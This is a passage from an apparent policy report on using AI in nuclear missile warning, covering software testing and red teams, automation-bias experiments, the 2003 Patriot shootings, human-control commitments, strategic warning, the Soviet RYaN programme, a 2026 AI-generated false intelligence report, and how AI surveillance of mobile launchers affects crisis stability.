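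As in tests for shared faults, an independent team should write the simulated cases. With two independent simulators, engineers can at least see how much the result depends on the assumptions. If a program detects 99% of missiles in one simulation and 80% in the other, the 99% is not a safe estimate. Similar results would be reassuring, but both teams might share a mistaken belief about the adversary.

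#### Red teams

A red team is a group that tries to make the system fail, for instance by supplying inconsistent data or corrupting a copy of the training set. Any weakness it finds is real, and engineers can fix it before an adversary exploits it. Finding none is much weaker evidence that the system is sound, because the result depends on the team's skill, time and access. The team should have more access than a likely attacker, since secrets can leak. It also needs an isolated copy of the system, so that its false data can't reach the live displays.

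Good results on all these tests would justify using the software to find missiles and draw attention to them. The results would be weaker grounds for letting it discard unfamiliar tracks before anyone sees them, because the tests are least informative about those tracks. Hruby and Miller wrote in 2021 that methods for testing military AI were at a very early stage. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop knew of no agreed process or metrics for judging proposals to add AI to nuclear command systems.

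## How officers use a machine's assessment

Even after software has passed its tests, its effect on a warning depends on the officers who read its output. An officer at a warning centre might see "probable attack, five missiles, 90%" and have two or three minutes to accept, question or reject the assessment.

We can use Bayes' rule to measure what an officer adds by treating the officer as another sensor. Suppose an officer accepts 90% of alerts about real attacks and 8% of false ones. The officer's acceptance then multiplies the odds of a real attack by 0.90/0.08, or about 11, which raises a 1% chance to about 10%. If an officer accepts every alert, the odds don't change, so the review takes time without protecting against false alarms, even though a person formally makes the decision.

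Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, such as a false report of an attack. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert, for instance because a filter discarded a real missile's track.

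The opposite problem, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable. People are especially prone to it after seeing the machine fail. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that result. Telling officers to distrust computers would therefore cause some disasters as well as prevent others.

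### Experiments on identifying aircraft

The largest relevant experiment is a survey of 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, Russia and China. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked them to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones:

1. Participants learned which features to look for and practised on five images, with feedback.
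2. They then saw ten more images, each for seven or ten seconds and with some features partly or fully hidden, and gave a first answer.
3. In most rounds they received a recommendation from what they were told was either an AI or a human analyst. The instructions described this adviser as extensively tested or as still in testing. Whether the recommendation was right or wrong was random.
4. They kept their first answer or changed it.

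People with moderate familiarity with AI were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice. In the statistical model, their chance of doing so was 29%, compared with 19% for the least familiar and 22% for the most familiar. Harder images raised the chance by about 3.5 percentage points, and each practice image a person identified correctly lowered it by about one point. Changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong, so these figures measure how persuadable people were more than how often the AI misled them.

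Kahn and colleagues measured the mistakes directly by giving the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also about 22 on average and had attended university. The table covers only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough to work out the right answer.

| | Cadets | Public |
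|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Rounds in which participants switched to a wrong AI answer | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rounds counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second row is a share of all rounds, including those in which the AI was right, so the third row is the better guide to what happens when a machine makes a mistake. For the cadets, the third row's margin of error runs from 4.4% to 12.1%.

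Cadets were much less likely than the public to make a mistake by following the AI. Their training may explain this, but they were also better at the task. The public did hardly better than guessing during practice, so they had little reason to stick to their first answers. The estimates in the third row adjust for practice scores and still show a large gap. The public also took the survey in 2022, before chatbots became common, which could account for some of the difference.

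The high rates of rejecting correct advice are probably weak evidence of distrust. Kahn and colleagues counted people as following the advice only if they changed their answer. They write that they considered only advice that contradicted the first answer, but their 516 cadet rounds are about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice, which suggests that they included rounds where the cadet and the AI already agreed. The AI would have been right in about 258 of these rounds. If the cadets were as accurate as in practice, their first answer would also have been right in about 200 of those 258. Most of the 229 rounds counted as rejections may therefore be ones where the cadet agreed with the AI.

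Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested, whether it was an AI or a human. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. A tested system deserves more trust in real life, but in the experiment the description had nothing to do with whether the advice was right, so cadets gained nothing by relying on the description. Warning officers could make a similar mistake if they trusted a certified program in a situation its tests had never covered.

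#### How far this applies to warning crews

The experiments differ from missile warning in ways that could push the error rate up or down:

- A warning crew works as a team, follows procedures and can call other command posts. Each participant worked alone.
- A crew has minutes instead of seconds, but faces far more stress. The cadets' reward was a bonus worth 0.1% of their course points.
- The AI in the experiments was wrong about half the time. A crew that had seen its software make thousands of correct identifications would have much more reason to trust it.
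- Participants could check the advice against a picture. An officer may be unable to check a score that a neural network has computed from dozens of features.
- The experiments could not measure errors of omission, because participants never had to notice something that the AI had failed to report.

The 8% is therefore not an estimate of how often a warning officer would accept a false alert. But the cadets made these errors on a simple task with the evidence in front of them, after committing to their own answer. This shows that even a person with military training may not really check a machine's assessment.

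### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. On March 23, a battery near the Kuwaiti border hit a British Tornado jet returning from a mission. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the battery's crew believed they were the target. On April 2, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after the system mistook it for a ballistic missile.

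The crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide. Their equipment sent the jet an automatic request to identify itself and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's own identification equipment had failed. The missing reply seemed to confirm the classification, although a friendly jet with broken equipment would fail to reply just as an enemy missile would. The British inquiry found that the crew's training had concentrated on recognising threats and had not prepared them to identify false alarms.

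Horowitz and Kahn describe the two shootings as a cascade of human and machine failures. An error in an automated aid started the cascade, and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings let it continue. Blaming the individual operators alone would therefore be misleading, because they were using the system much as the Army had taught them to.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war, while Patriot batteries engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. With so many friendly flights, even a very rare classification error was likely to produce a false alarm eventually.

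Nuclear warning has more safeguards than a Patriot battery, whose crew could fire on its own judgement. A warning officer can only pass a report to people who will question it. But a warning centre could face the same three conditions at once: a confident classification, very little time, and a second check that seems independent but cannot distinguish a real attack from a false alarm.

### Displays and training that help people check

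*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) studies accidents involving Tesla's driver assistance, airliners, and Army and Navy air defences. It concludes that organisations can reduce automation bias through training, design and better processes. There is much less evidence on which designs work. None of the measurements below come from missile warning.

#### Showing uncertainty

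A general statement that a system is reliable can change people's behaviour without helping them tell good advice from bad, as it did with the cadets. An uncertainty estimate is more useful if it varies from one alert to the next and the officer can see the cause, such as "only one satellite has a clear view". According to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

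#### Showing each sensor separately

A display that shows the infrared and radar tracks beside the combined one preserves the kind of disagreement that helped officers recognise the false alarm of June 3, 1980, but it takes longer to read. A reasonable compromise would be to show the combined track by default and automatically add the separate ones when they disagree. No published experiment seems to have measured how much this would improve officers' decisions.

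#### Asking for a human judgement first

Officers who record their own view before seeing the machine's have something to compare it with. The same review finds that the most effective designs make people engage critically with a machine's output and verify it independently. Both aircraft experiments required every participant to answer before seeing the machine's assessment, so they can't show how much this helped, but they do show that it isn't a complete remedy.

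A warning centre could get the same benefit without losing time by hiding the AI's score from one of two officers. Suppose each officer would accept 8% of false alerts. If their errors are independent, both would accept only 0.64% of them. If both follow the same score, they make the same mistakes and the rate stays at 8%. A disagreement between the officers should start an investigation, not cancel the alert.

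#### Training with planted errors

Instructors can plant wrong assessments in exercises so that crews learn to recognize them. The West Point results fit the idea that training helps, but Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin did not test any particular kind of training and say they cannot prove that training caused the difference. The 2023 Political Declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, urges states to reduce automation bias by training personnel in the limits of AI systems, but it does not mention planted errors.

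### Fewer false alerts, less practice

Better software could make this training more necessary. Lyell and Coiera concluded in a 2016 review, also cited in the West Point study, that people make significantly more automation bias errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. People seem to check a machine's output less when they rarely find errors in it.

Officers also get less practice at rejecting false warnings when software makes them rarer. Suppose a system produces one false warning of attack every 1,000 days. An officer who spends three years in the job and is on duty a quarter of the time has about a 24% chance of facing at least one. If better software cuts the rate to one in 10,000 days, the chance falls to under 3%. Nearly every officer who then faced a false warning would never have rejected one before, and probably would not have a colleague who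 had.

Fewer false warnings are still clearly better. If the number of false warnings fell by 90% but the share that officers wrongly accepted rose from 8% to 20%, the number accepted would still fall by 75%. That is less than the 90% expected if the share had stayed the same, but training officers with planted errors could recover the difference. One planted error a month would give each officer 36 cases in three years.

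If every planted alert in an exercise is false, officers will learn that rejecting is always the right answer, so instructors should include simulated attacks that officers should accept. Running drills on live screens would be dangerous because an officer could reasonably assume that any alert was another drill. With one planted alert a month and a real attack expected once in 100,000 days, drills would outnumber real attacks by more than 3,000 to one. A separate simulator avoids this problem and the risk of test data leaking into the live system, as it did in 1979.

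### What the rules on human control cover

Nearly all the public commitments concern the decision to use nuclear weapons, and only some extend to the warning that precedes it. Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the wording of seven nuclear-armed states. These are the main commitments:

| Commitment | What people are to control | Does it cover warning? |
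|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Yes, if the action is "critical" |
| Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| US defence act for fiscal 2025 | The execution of the president's decisions | Not directly |
| US Strategic Command, March 2025 | All actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions | Yes, if the action is "critical" |
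| China, November 2025 | All relevant weapons systems | Unclear |
| India, February 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons | No |
| United States, May 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decisions | Yes, but the extent is unclear |
| Russia, 2026 | Human judgement plays a "decisive role" in the nuclear field | Unclear |

The fullest American statement is *Statement of General Anthony J. Cotton* (Cotton, 2025), Senate testimony by the head of Strategic Command at the time. Cotton promised a human "in the loop" and said that AI would remain subordinate to human authority and accountability. The Trump administration's report of May 2026 repeats the promise of a human "in the loop" but omits the phrase "all actions critical to". The omission may only shorten the wording, or it may allow a single human check where the older text seemed to require several.

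Neither text specifies which actions are critical, so it is unclear whether a program may discard false tracks on its own. If discarding a track counts as critical to informing the president, a person has to check each one, and the program saves little work. If it doesn't count, the promise allows software to decide which tracks the officers never see. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of "in the loop" doesn't resolve this, because it requires a human operator to select and authorise the targets that a weapon attacks, and a warning system doesn't attack anything.

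American law is narrower still. Section 1638 of the defence act states that AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards, and gives three examples: the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the need for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. Software could apparently produce the entire attack assessment without breaking that rule, as long as people still carried out the order. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, published by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, says outright that the policy allows AI in early warning.

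Congress considered further rules in 2026. In June, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reported that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the next defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. A separate Senate bill would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon (Congress Docket, *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*). Both measures concern the use of weapons, so they would probably not cover a warning program that only advises people. Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December.

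In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. It passed by a large majority, but the United States and Russia voted against it. On December 4, 2026, a conference of the 75 states that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control. According to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), all nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted the conference.

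The use of AI has spread. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes Strategic Command's current commander as saying in March that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" and help it interpret vast streams of data. The quotation does not show whether those streams include missile-warning data. Scharre and Depp's example of continuing work on AI in nuclear command is cybersecurity, a much less worrying use than attack assessment.

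### Making human control testable

Having someone press a button is enough to keep a promise that a human will be "in the loop". Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, calls the principle necessary but insufficient, because states have not agreed on definitions, rules or ways of holding each other to account. SIPRI (2025) suggests that future talks define exactly how much human control is required and set clear red lines.

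Agreement on definitions will be difficult. Russia supports human control in general but opposes putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because, it argues, they have no clear legal definition. This objection may be partly tactical, but the terms are vague, and a measurable standard would fix that better than replacing "meaningful" with another adjective.

Kimball proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. In a warning system, a firebreak could stop an AI-generated alert from reaching the forces until an officer released it. Engineers could test this by feeding false alerts into an isolated copy of the system and checking that none got through. A firebreak can ensure that an officer acts, but it would not show whether the officer had thought about the alert.

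Exercises could measure that part of human control:

- **Rejecting false alerts.** Crews face planted errors mixed with simulated attacks. If they correctly reject 60 false alerts out of 60, the rule of three puts their true rate of wrongful acceptance below about 5%.
- **Accepting real ones.** The same crews have to recognise the simulated attacks, since a crew that rejects everything would pass the first test.
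- **Independence from the score.** Two similar groups of crews see the same sensor data with different AI scores. If the score changes their decisions even when the data clearly contradict it, the crews are not providing an independent check.
- **Working without the software.** Crews make an assessment within the normal time after the AI has been switched off.

Governments would have to choose the pass marks, and the results would apply only to situations like those in the exercises. The tests would also need to include tracks the software had discarded. War on the Rocks has warned that errors can spread undetected through complex systems whether or not people remain in the loop.

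One state could hardly verify another's results, because the warning software and procedures it would have to inspect are among a government's most closely guarded secrets. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, acknowledges this difficulty and recommends self-imposed limits. The United States could start by defining which warning functions count as "critical to informing" the president and by requiring the tests before new software enters service. It could publish the definition and the kinds of test but withhold the scores, from which an adversary might learn how often US crews dismiss a real attack.

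## Warning before a launch, and how rivals read it

Tactical warning starts only after a missile launches, so it gives a government half an hour at most. Strategic warning could come days earlier, because it depends on signs that forces are getting ready, such as mobile launchers leaving their garages, bombers dispersing to other airfields, or more submarines than usual putting to sea. Armed forces hope AI will pick out these signs sooner than analysts can. Rivals may regard the same surveillance as a way to find their missiles and destroy them first.

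### How software looks for preparations

Strategic warning requires a record of what is normal. An image model can count the launchers, trucks and submarines at each base in successive satellite images. Other software can track the volume and pattern of radio signals, and a language model can process news, official statements and intelligence reports in many languages. Software then compares each day's figures with the usual range for that base and season, and alerts an analyst if several are unusual at once. The analyst can ask for a closer look from another satellite or decide that the activity is an exercise.

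The CIA used simple warning software before chatbots became common. According to Fortune (2024), it alerted analysts outside working hours to possibly important developments. The alert could not describe a classified event, so it amounted to "here's something you need to come in and look at."

Even if a program detected every preparation for a launch, each detection would be weak evidence of an attack, because forces prepare for exercises far more often than for war. Suppose a country readies part of its missile force 20 times a year for exercises, and the chance of attack is 1 in 100,000 a day, as in the earlier examples. A program that caught every preparation would then report about 5,500 exercises for each real attack. Analysts could rule out many of these from the time of year or the units involved, but an attacker could disguise its preparations as an annual exercise.

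Silo-based missiles on alert and missiles on submarines already at sea can launch within minutes, with almost no visible preparation. Strategic warning is therefore most useful against bombers, submarines in port, and mobile missiles that normally stay in garrison.

### NORAD's claim of several days

The best-known American claim comes from the Global Information Dominance Experiments, a series of trials in which military commands shared data and used machine learning to analyse it. General Glen VanHerck, who then led NORAD and Northern Command, described the results on July 28, 2021, after a third experiment involving all 11 combatant commands. Defense Daily reported that if the analysis of one sensor's data passed a set threshold, the system would direct another sensor, such as an imaging satellite, to take a closer look. VanHerck said this gave days of notice rather than minutes or hours,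 enough time to move forces, send the adversary a message or offer the president ways to deter an attack.

VanHerck gave no test data, and there seem to be no published results to support the claim. To judge it, outsiders would need to know which events the software anticipated, whether it did so live or on old recordings, and how many of its alerts were false. He also said NORAD's Pathfinder analysed all the raw data from northern air defence radars, about 98% of which had previously gone unexamined. That figure doesn't show how much warning Pathfinder produced.

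False alerts matter more when warning times are longer. Suppose software watches 500 sites and wrongly reports unusual activity at each one once a year, which is about 1.4 false alerts a day. If each takes three days to resolve, a commander will have about four open at any moment. Days of notice would be valuable only if officers could tell which alerts to take seriously.

VanHerck was also talking about defending North America in general, including against bombers and cruise missiles. His statement is plausible for a large movement of forces, which takes days to organise and leaves many traces, but it is not evidence that software can give days' notice of a nuclear missile launch.

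### What AI can forecast

*Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) examines the wider question of whether AI can assess geopolitical events. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank that promotes competitiveness in AI, produced the study with Britain's Alan Turing Institute. The study draws on a review of three years of literature, an evaluation of commercial tools, and interviews with officials, academics and companies. It found no AI system that could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints.

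They divide existing models into three types, and the more specific the prediction, the shorter the time it covers:

| What the model predicts | How far ahead | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How unstable a country is | Years | Often tells experts what they already know |
| The outcome of an expected event, such as an election | Months | Sensitive to changes in the input data |
| Where an event will happen | Days to weeks | Works only for closely watched areas |

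The third type is most like nuclear warning, because analysts use it to work out where troops are and where they might go next.

Balakrishnan and colleagues identify two main obstacles. The first is that conflict data is scarce and inconsistent. Most collections hold between a few dozen and a few hundred examples, while the interviewees wanted tens of thousands. Weather forecasters can learn about cyclones from ordinary storms, which are milder versions of them, but a war is not simply a larger border incident. The second obstacle is that wars depend on individual decisions, which may be impulsive or deliberately hidden. Some interviewees doubted that AI would ever identify the moment a conflict would break out.

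Two narrower uses are more promising, according to the study: tracking indicators of risk more accurately, and quickly laying out what might happen after a sudden shock. It compares this to tracking dry wood and predicting a forest fire's path without knowing when someone will strike the match. It also recommends giving analysts the outputs of several models to compare, as data points, not finished intelligence.

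Balakrishnan and colleagues relied on interviews and did not run their own forecasting test. They finished in April 2025, and AI models have improved greatly since then. Better models can read more material and reason about it more carefully, which weakens the finding that no system is reliable, but the shortage of data remains.

One success the study mentions is the company Rhombus Power's reportedly accurate prediction of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Its software draws on more than 5,000 streams of data in 250 languages, according to Fortune. But the American government also publicly predicted the invasion, using satellite pictures and other intelligence, so the case does not show what the software added. One correct prediction is also weak evidence of reliability without a count of the software's false alarms.

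### RYaN, the Soviet attempt

In 1981 the KGB and Soviet military intelligence began a programme to compute the danger of attack. It was called RYaN, after the Russian words for nuclear missile attack. Officers abroad looked for signs that the West was preparing a first strike, and a computer model in Moscow assessed the balance of power.

A 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which the US government declassified in 2015, describes the model. The model held about 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data, built around factors that its designers thought had been decisive in the Second World War. It set American power at 100. The designers thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60 or above, but by 1984 the Soviet score was about 45.

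A falling score was evidence of economic and military trends, but Soviet leaders needed to know whether the United States intended to attack. A country can become relatively weaker without its rival planning an attack. And since the Soviet Union had never suffered a nuclear attack, the designers had no way to check whether 60 was the right threshold.

The reports from abroad had a different fault. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later explained that his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming but sent alarming details because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow took the reports as confirmation and asked for more. It also misunderstood what was normal in Britain, and told officers to watch the price paid to blood donors, though British donors are not paid.

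Bayes' rule shows how much damage selective reporting can do. Suppose officers watch for 20 independent signs. Each has a 30% chance of appearing on an ordinary day and a 60% chance before an attack. A sign that appears doubles the odds of attack, while a missing one multiplies them by 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. On a typical ordinary day, six signs appear and 14 do not:

2⁶ × (0.4/0.7)¹⁴ ≈ 0.025

The full set of observations cuts the odds of attack to a fortieth of their earlier value. If officers report only the six signs that appeared, the computer multiplies the odds by 64. The arithmetic is correct both times, and a far more capable model would make the same error if it received only the alarming reports.

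Historians disagree about how dangerous RYaN was. The advisory board thought Soviet leaders might have genuinely feared an attack during Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. The historian Simon Miles has since argued that the war scare is largely a myth. Whether or not RYaN brought the world close to war, it is good evidence that a warning programme can produce its own alarming data.

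Modern software could avoid some of these faults. Satellites record quiet days as well as busy ones, so a program can learn what is normal and count the signs that are missing. But the human reports fed into the program would still reflect what headquarters had asked for.

### The Chinese ship in 2026

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that wrongly stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had produced the report with a chatbot. The military began planning a response, as Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed for CNN in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

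Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, sets out the sequence that CNN's four anonymous sources described:

1. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, its list of cargo.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn this answer into a standard intelligence report.
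4. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Two of the sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board it and that aircraft were already in the air.
5. Officials looked at the underlying intelligence, found the mistake and stopped the operation.

CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. US Central Command, which oversees American forces in the region, did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

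One source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war". Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, says it could have led to human extinction. Both claims seem too strong given the published facts. Boarding a Chinese ship would have caused a serious crisis, but China would have had many responses short of war. The account also rests on anonymous sources. Biddle more convincingly stresses that the error happened under direct human supervision.

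This was a failure of intelligence analysis, not of missile warning. No satellite or radar reported a launch. Nobody had to decide within minutes, so officials had time to go back to the original intelligence and find the error. The case is relevant because strategic warning depends on such reports. The standard format apparently made the chatbot's answer look like ordinary intelligence, and readers could not see how little supported it. CNN also found that the military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for checking AI-produced information.

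A similar mistake about missile forces could affect tactical warning by raising the base rate that officers assume. In the earlier example of two sensors that share 10% of their false alarms, a false report that a rival was readying its missiles could lead officers to treat a double alarm as 91% likely to be real instead of 9%, even if every sensor was working normally.

### The same surveillance can guide a first strike

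A satellite picture of a mobile launcher leaving its garage gives warning that a country may be preparing to launch a missile, and it also shows where the missile is. Countries put missiles on trucks so that an enemy cannot find and destroy them all, and AI that tracks the trucks undermines that protection.

Faster processing greatly reduces the area in which a mobile launcher could be. Suppose a launcher can drive at 40 km an hour in any direction. An hour after a satellite takes its picture, it could be anywhere in an area of about 5,000 square km. If software finds the launcher in the picture and reports its position within five minutes, the area is only about 35 square km.

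The attacker's weapon also takes time to arrive. During the 30-minute flight of an intercontinental missile, the launcher could move anywhere within an area of about 1,260 square km. If one warhead destroys launchers within 3 km, the attacker would need at least 44 warheads to cover that area. With a submarine-launched missile that arrives in 12 minutes, the attacker would need about seven. Launchers mostly keep to roads, so they are easier to hit than these figures suggest, but instant analysis alone would not make them easy targets. The attacker would need to follow them continuously or strike from close by.

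Warning and targeting need very different levels of performance. The table assumes that ten launchers leave their base and that surveillance finds each one independently:

| Chance of finding each launcher | Chance of finding at least one | Chance of finding all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | Under 0.001% |
| 60% | 99.99% | 0.6% |
| 90% | Practically 100% | 35% |
| 99% | Practically 100% | 90% |

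Fairly poor surveillance is enough to notice that launchers have left their bases. Raising the chance of finding each launcher from 60% to 99% hardly improves the warning, but it turns a hopeless first strike into one that might work. A rival therefore has reason to be suspicious of very precise tracking, even if the country doing the tracking wants it only for warning. A larger force is safer, since surveillance with a 99% chance of finding each launcher would have only a 37% chance of finding all 100.

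### Chinese fears

Chinese military researchers have written about this danger for years. In 2018, according to the Jamestown Foundation, a scholar at China's National Defense University argued that long-range conventional weapons could threaten an adversary's nuclear forces. AI has a larger role in recent work.

On November 23, 2026, Chris Buckley of the New York Times published a review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies, summarised in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's deterrent depends on enough missiles surviving a first strike to hit back, and the Chinese researchers fear that AI will help American forces detect, track and destroy those missiles faster. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told Buckley that Beijing expects AI to make it much harder for its missiles to survive.

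Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing predicted that the United States could cut its decision-making time from 15–30 minutes to "90 seconds or less". The prediction looks implausible for an American response to an attack, given how long people take to check a warning and reach the president. It is more plausible for one part of a first strike, such as choosing weapons for a launcher that a satellite has just found, because the attacker picks the moment and can have its leaders ready.

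Press accounts have also been unclear about whose decision time would shrink. The quoted sentence is about American decisions, but *بكين تدق ناقوس الخطر.. «خوارزميات» واشنطن تزلزل الردع النووي* (2026), an account of the same review in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, presents 90 seconds as the time available for decisions in a nuclear crisis generally. American software could leave Chinese leaders less notice before a launch if it let the United States plan and order a strike sooner, but it cannot shorten a missile's flight to China.

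Chinese experts may be overestimating American capabilities. In a 2020 study, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that they tended to credit the United States with better military AI than public sources supported, sometimes on the basis of outdated projections. It compared this to American fears of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union during the Cold War. American AI has advanced greatly since 2020, so any overestimate may now be smaller. Either way, China will prepare for the capabilities it believes the United States has.

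The studies are also only indirect evidence of what China's leaders think, since military researchers everywhere have reason to stress a rival's strengths. Not all of them favour more AI in response. Al Bayan describes a 2026 study from two Chinese military institutes which warns that hasty use of AI in command systems could amplify false or misleading data in a crisis and push commanders into disastrous decisions.

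### Launching on warning

A country that fears losing its missiles can hide them better, build more, or plan to launch them before the enemy's warheads arrive. China appears to be doing all three. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the country's arsenal grew from about 290 warheads in 2019 to about 620, and that it has built some 320 silos since 2020. About a third of the silos at the new bases held missiles, according to US intelligence cited by Liang (2026) in *Arms Control Today*. The Pentagon says China has begun building a launch-on-warning capability (the term usually means the same as "launch under attack").

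Silos make quick launching more attractive. Their positions are fixed and any good satellite can find them, so AI adds little to the threat they already face. Missiles on trucks, however, depend on hiding. If Chinese leaders stop trusting those missiles to stay hidden, they will have more reason to rely on silo missiles that they can fire within minutes.

Some officials in Washington think China wants parity with the United States or a force for limited nuclear war. Zhang argues from Chinese-language sources that China is building up mainly because it fears its force would not survive a first strike, and that the force's final size will depend heavily on American missile defences and weapons that could destroy it. If Zhang is right, AI surveillance would add to the buildup. Outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation is correct, because a force built to survive a first strike can look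 much like one built for other purposes.

China says it will never use nuclear weapons first, and repeated this in a November 2025 white paper. Launching in response to a real attack would probably fit that policy, but a launch triggered by a false alarm would break it by accident. China's warning system is new and has little public record of false alarms, so its officers may have had less practice at rejecting them than American or Russian officers.

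Russia's published policy already allowed a response to reliable data on a missile launch. A revision in November 2024 extended this to mass launches of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones that cross its border. These attacks are harder to assess than a salvo of ballistic missiles because many weapons of the same types carry conventional warheads. Podvig thinks that in practice the General Staff would still wait for nuclear explosions before responding, but outsiders can't confirm this.

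### When better warning steadies a crisis

The case for better warning is that leaders who can see what a rival is doing have less reason to assume the worst. Balakrishnan and colleagues stress that earlier warning gives governments time for diplomacy or deterrence. An attacker who expects the other side to detect its preparations also loses much of the benefit of surprise.

Good surveillance can reassure people when it finds no preparations for an attack. Suppose it detects 90% of real preparations and raises a false alert 5% of the time when there are none. If it reports no preparations, the odds of attack fall by a factor of 0.95/0.10, or about ten. In the example above, an alarm from both sensors would then have a 1% chance of being real instead of 9%. The benefit nearly disappears if the suspected attack would use missiles that are always on alert, because there would be few preparations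 to detect.

Both views can be right, under different conditions:

| Condition | Better warning steadies a crisis if | It makes a crisis worse if |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Surveillance notices large movements but loses individual launchers | Surveillance can follow nearly every launcher |
| Survival | The rival has other forces, such as submarines, that would survive | The rival depends on a small number of hidden missiles |
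| Balance | Both sides can see each other's preparations | Only one side can |
| Belief | Each side judges the other's abilities realistically | One side imagines that the other can find everything |
| Response | An alert leads to questions and consultation | An alert leads to visible military preparations |

The case in the last row could cause trouble even between two cautious governments. If one disperses its launchers to protect them, the other's software reports the movement. The second government may then disperse its own launchers for the same reason, which the first government's software reports in turn. Faster software on both sides would leave less time between these steps for either government to ask what the other was doing.

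The first three conditions hold better between the United States and Russia than between the United States and China, although Russia's shortage of satellites weakens the balance. The United States and Russia both have large forces, including submarines at sea. China has a smaller arsenal, and Zhang notes that its submarine force faces real limits. The steadying view should become more accurate for China as its surviving forces grow, though both sides would then have larger arsenals.

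### Sharing the benefit

Launch notification is the simplest way for governments to share some of the benefit of warning without sharing the surveillance that finds launchers. In a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missile launches, including the date, the launch area and the area where the missile would land. Russia inherited the agreement and said in 2023 that it would keep to it even while suspending New START, the treaty that limited the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. New START expired in February 2026 with no successor (Perry World House, *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape*, 2026).

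China and Russia have a launch notification agreement, but there is no public sign of a standing one between China and the United States. Such an agreement would be useful, since China tested missiles over the Pacific in 2024 and again in July 2026, and it would reveal little, because satellites detect such launches anyway. The notices would need to go straight to the warning centres in a form that software can read, so that they do not get lost in a ministry, as Norway's notice apparently did in 1995.

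Data exchange goes further, because each side shares what its sensors detect. The United States and Russia tried this around New Year 2000, when both feared that computers would misread the date. Russian officers sat beside American officers in Colorado and watched American warning data. In June 2000 the two presidents agreed to set up a permanent joint centre in Moscow, but it never opened.

A shared feed helps most with launches by other countries, space launches and tests. If Russian radar detected an unexplained rocket, American satellite data could show where it came from and perhaps what kind it was. The feed would be much less helpful if Russia suspected an American attack, because the United States would report no launch even if it had attacked. Live data with a long record of matching Russia's own sensors would be harder to fake than a phone call, but Russian officers could not rely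 on it completely.

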